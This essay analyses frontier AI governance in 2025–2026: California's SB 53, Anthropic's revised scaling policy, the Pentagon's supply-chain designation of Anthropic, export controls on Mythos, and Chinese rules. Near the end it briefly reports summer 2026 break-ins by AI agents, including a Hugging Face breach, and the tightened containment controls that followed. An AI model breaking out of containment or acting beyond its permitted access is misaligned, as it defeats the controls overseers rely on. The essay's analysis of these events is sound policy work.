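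Defenders of SB 53 can reply that only a weaker law could pass. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This answers the charge of strong capture well, since Californians are better off with published frameworks and protected whistleblowers than with another vetoed bill. But it doesn't answer the charge of weak capture, because the companies' opposition may be why a stronger law could not pass. The reply is also less convincing for audits than for the other two clauses, because the committee that added audits to SB 53 approved the bill 10–0, and Illinois enacted an audit requirement the next year.

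The best evidence about why SB 53 changed comes from the legislature. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the removal of audits first among the changes. Every opponent the committee named was a business or technology group. It did not record who had asked for which change, so the evidence connects the removal of audits to industry in general but not to any one company.

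The reasons for the SB 1047 veto are less clear. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models. If that was his main concern, it is odd that he later signed SB 53, whose revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of its duties. Company pressure could explain the mismatch, but so could worry about the state's economy or advice from critics outside the big developers. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the working group, had publicly opposed SB 1047, though she was also running her own AI company.

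The removal of audits from SB 53 therefore comes closest to meeting the whole test, as a case of weak capture. But Carpenter and Moss's definition requires consistent or repeated steering, and one clause in one state falls short of that. New York's removal of outside evaluation may be a second instance, while Illinois is a clear counterexample. On the shutdown duty and the ban on release, policy clearly moved toward the companies' position, but whether this harmed the public and what caused it remain undecided.

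Learning better explains what legislators kept. They adopted frameworks that several companies had already used for two years and that outside experts supported. The 2030 start date for audits also looks like learning, since the committee had a practical reason for the delay. When legislators dropped audits, the committee cited opposition and made no finding that audits would not work.

Enforcement may provide a cleaner test. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes that elected representatives have passed, the executive has signed and the courts have upheld. This definition can't show that the public lost when SB 1047 failed, because the bill never became a statute. SB 53 did become one, so if California's Attorney General repeatedly ignored clear breaches of it after pressure from developers, outsiders could compare what the law requires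 with what the state enforces.

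## When company and government approaches diverge

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from defence contracts, restricted exports of the company's Mythos model, and turned down AI companies' requests for national rules. These conflicts suggest that the industry has not fully captured the government. Companies also diverged from governments, most visibly when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development.

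### Competition: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to stop training a new model if it became as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready. Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026 with the plans and conditions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the table, ASL-3 refers to the stricter safeguards that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4.

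| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its leading rivals can show strong safety measures that it has not matched |
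| Less careful rivals | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would press the US government to regulate | The two promises to delay do not apply |
| Protecting weights from foreign states | Required before a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the industry |

Both remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

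Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument that a pause by a careful company would make the world less safe depends on how much that company improves its rivals' behaviour, which nobody knows. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds three. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from about four points to three. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk by more than one point, perhaps because the rival has less safety research to borrow.

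Anthropic also gave two practical reasons. The first is that test results are ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people. The second reason is that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

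According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who read an early draft of the policy, was less severe. He told TIME, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

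Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, but under the new policy it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

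GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that using the footnote instead would have given it a reason to understate the risk its own models added. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. But they argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, since regulation is the obvious way to solve one.

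Anthropic's text supports that criticism. The company wrote that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations, and that countries should harmonise any national rules. No American law yet establishes such oversight, and SB 53 does not even require a developer to say when it would stop.

Competition is therefore a plausible cause, though Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet faced the choice it described, in which pausing would let less careful rivals take the lead. The evidence for this cause is the company's own account of its reasons, and there is no case in which competition prevented a pause.

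### A change of government priorities

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

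Both institutes kept testing unreleased models after they were renamed, although the new names suggest a retreat from safety. The risks they still covered are the ones most company frameworks start with. The change brought governments closer to companies in scope, because the institutes paid less attention to bias and discrimination, which most company frameworks had never covered.

A wider gap opened between the federal government and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he created the Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

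The order did not cancel any law. Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally cannot displace state AI laws of this kind without an act of Congress. The task force can ask a court to strike one down, but only on a legal ground, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute or an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade. The order also did not stop two states from adopting new frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following May.

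As of early December 2026, Congress had still not overridden the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which would block new state duties, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the president who signed the order can still veto legislation.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have supported preemption, while Anthropic has opposed it. A company that complies with California's SB 53 may therefore side with either the state or the White House in this dispute.

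### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer may want fewer restrictions than a regulator would. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts of what happened next.

Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits. The department was satisfied enough with them to give the company a top-secret clearance and, in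 July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

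On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act. The Biden administration had used the same act in 2023 to make companies hand over safety information.

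The two threats are hard to reconcile because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The company challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

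| Question | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose interference counts as a risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
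| Did skipping the required procedure matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
| Is the designation valid? | No | Yes, by two judges to one |

The appeals court gave the government considerable deference. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in his favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the California court had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The refusals are thin evidence that a military version would fail in combat. The dissenting judge in Washington thought FASCSA required a malicious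 motive too.

The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The majority of the judges still found a risk because the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the department does with it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main safeguards in company frameworks. Under this ruling, the same training can help justify excluding the company from defence work.

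Seventeen former national security officials made a similar objection in October. They told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department can reasonably reply that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. But it could have acted on that principle by buying from another company, which the California court said it was free to do.

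Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

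Both rulings stand for now, so the California court's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. The department had planned to finish removing the company's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The California court noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

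### National security and exports

Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was good at hacking. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that restricted who abroad could have Mythos. Both therefore agreed that such a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they had different ways of deciding who should have access.

Under its own framework, a company can offer a model with good enough safeguards to anyone who accepts the company's terms. Export controls, by contrast, depend on where a recipient is or which country it belongs to. A bank in Frankfurt with excellent security could meet the company's requirements and still need the American government's permission.

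The directive also caused conflict between governments, since the EU had to wait months to test Mythos. But this is only one case, and Anthropic might have withheld Mythos from many of the same foreign customers even without the directive.

### Different political systems

In the United States and Europe, companies wrote frontier safety frameworks before governments required them. In China, government rules came first, with the Interim Measures for generative AI in August 2023, a month before Anthropic's first framework. The Measures require a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, the company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights.

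A technical standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, including banned content, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. The standard, which is formally a recommendation, sets numerical thresholds for evaluating models before release. Zhang and colleagues take these thresholds as evidence that Chinese regulators would be willing to set measurable limits for more severe dangers too.

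Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises, but largely through state-backed bodies. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and have red teams attack them. A July 2025 version also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

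The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, wrote the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" that work as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A model nearing a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can stop its development or release. One red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels work much the same way.

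| Question | China | United States and European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted first? | The state, in August 2023 | Companies, from September 2023 |
| Does a model need a government check before release? | Yes, for many public services | No |
| What do the binding rules for these models mainly address? | Harmful content and ordinary security | Catastrophic harm, and in the EU also manipulation |
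| Who has published frameworks with capability thresholds? | The Shanghai AI Laboratory; no Chinese company is on METR's list | Most leading developers |

The two systems are more alike in the risks they recognize. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues describe a growing global convergence around frontier safety frameworks, but their evidence comes mostly from documents.

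Chinese regulators can also keep a model off the market if it fails their assessment, a power their American counterparts lack. They could use it against models that fail tests for weapons or loss of control by adding those tests to the existing assessment. American states would first have to pass a ban on release like the one legislators dropped from the RAISE Act. China's approach therefore differs from the Western one mainly because the state uses its power for other purposes.

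Some weaknesses are common to many political systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### When companies asked for rules

Companies usually want lighter rules than legislators propose, but in September 2026 two leading AI companies asked the federal government for more regulation. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Axios reported that Trump rejected new guardrails within days, saying that the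 only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Amodei's proposal follows from the reasoning behind Anthropic's February policy. A company that won't slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it should want everyone to slow down together. Anthropic could invite evaluators without anyone's permission, but a joint slowdown is harder. American antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so even willing companies might need the government's help.

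OpenAI's request is harder to interpret because the company also supports preemption of state laws. A mandatory national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, or milder. If OpenAI supported a strict federal law that left the state laws in place, that would be better evidence that it wanted more regulation overall.

The president refused compulsory oversight but accepted some other forms. He had signed the June order on voluntary testing, and later in September he signed the White House accord with six companies.

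In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the largest models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Developers that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and it would then need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

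### Did the summer's incidents change the relationship?

The Hugging Face breach and the other break-ins by AI agents gave companies and governments the same problem at the same time. OpenAI soon tightened its controls for containing models during testing, and federal agencies soon issued similar voluntary practices, though NIST had begun work on the subject before the breach.

The incidents divided companies and governments over legal responsibility. California sued OpenAI, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and uncertainty about whether the AI Act covers models in testing became an active dispute.

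The incidents came too late to explain the year's earlier conflicts. Anthropic changed its policy in February, the Pentagon designated the company in March, and the export directive came a month before the Hugging Face breach. The calls for national rules and a slower pace came about two months after the incidents, though Anthropic had set out much of the reasoning in February.

| Condition | Direction it pushes | Strength of the evidence |
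|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies | Apart: Anthropic weakened a promise as states were adding duties | Moderate; Anthropic names competition as a reason, but acted before a rival forced the choice |
| New government priorities | Apart between Washington and the states; closer between the test institutes and company frameworks on which risks count | Strong for the federal–state split; weaker for the institutes, whose new names changed their testing less than their stated aims |
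| The state as a customer | Apart: the Pentagon treated limits on use as a supply risk | Strong on the facts, which a court record documents; one company, and the legal outcome is still open |
| National security controls | Apart on who may have a model; together on whether it is dangerous | Weak; a single case |
| Different political systems | Apart on legal instruments; closer on the risks that documents name | Strong for the texts; weak for what developers do |
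| Companies seeking rules that the president opposes | Apart on whether rules should be compulsory | Strong on public positions; weak on OpenAI's motives |
| Serious incidents | Together on technical practice; apart on legal responsibility | Moderate; the timing fits, but some of the work had begun earlier |
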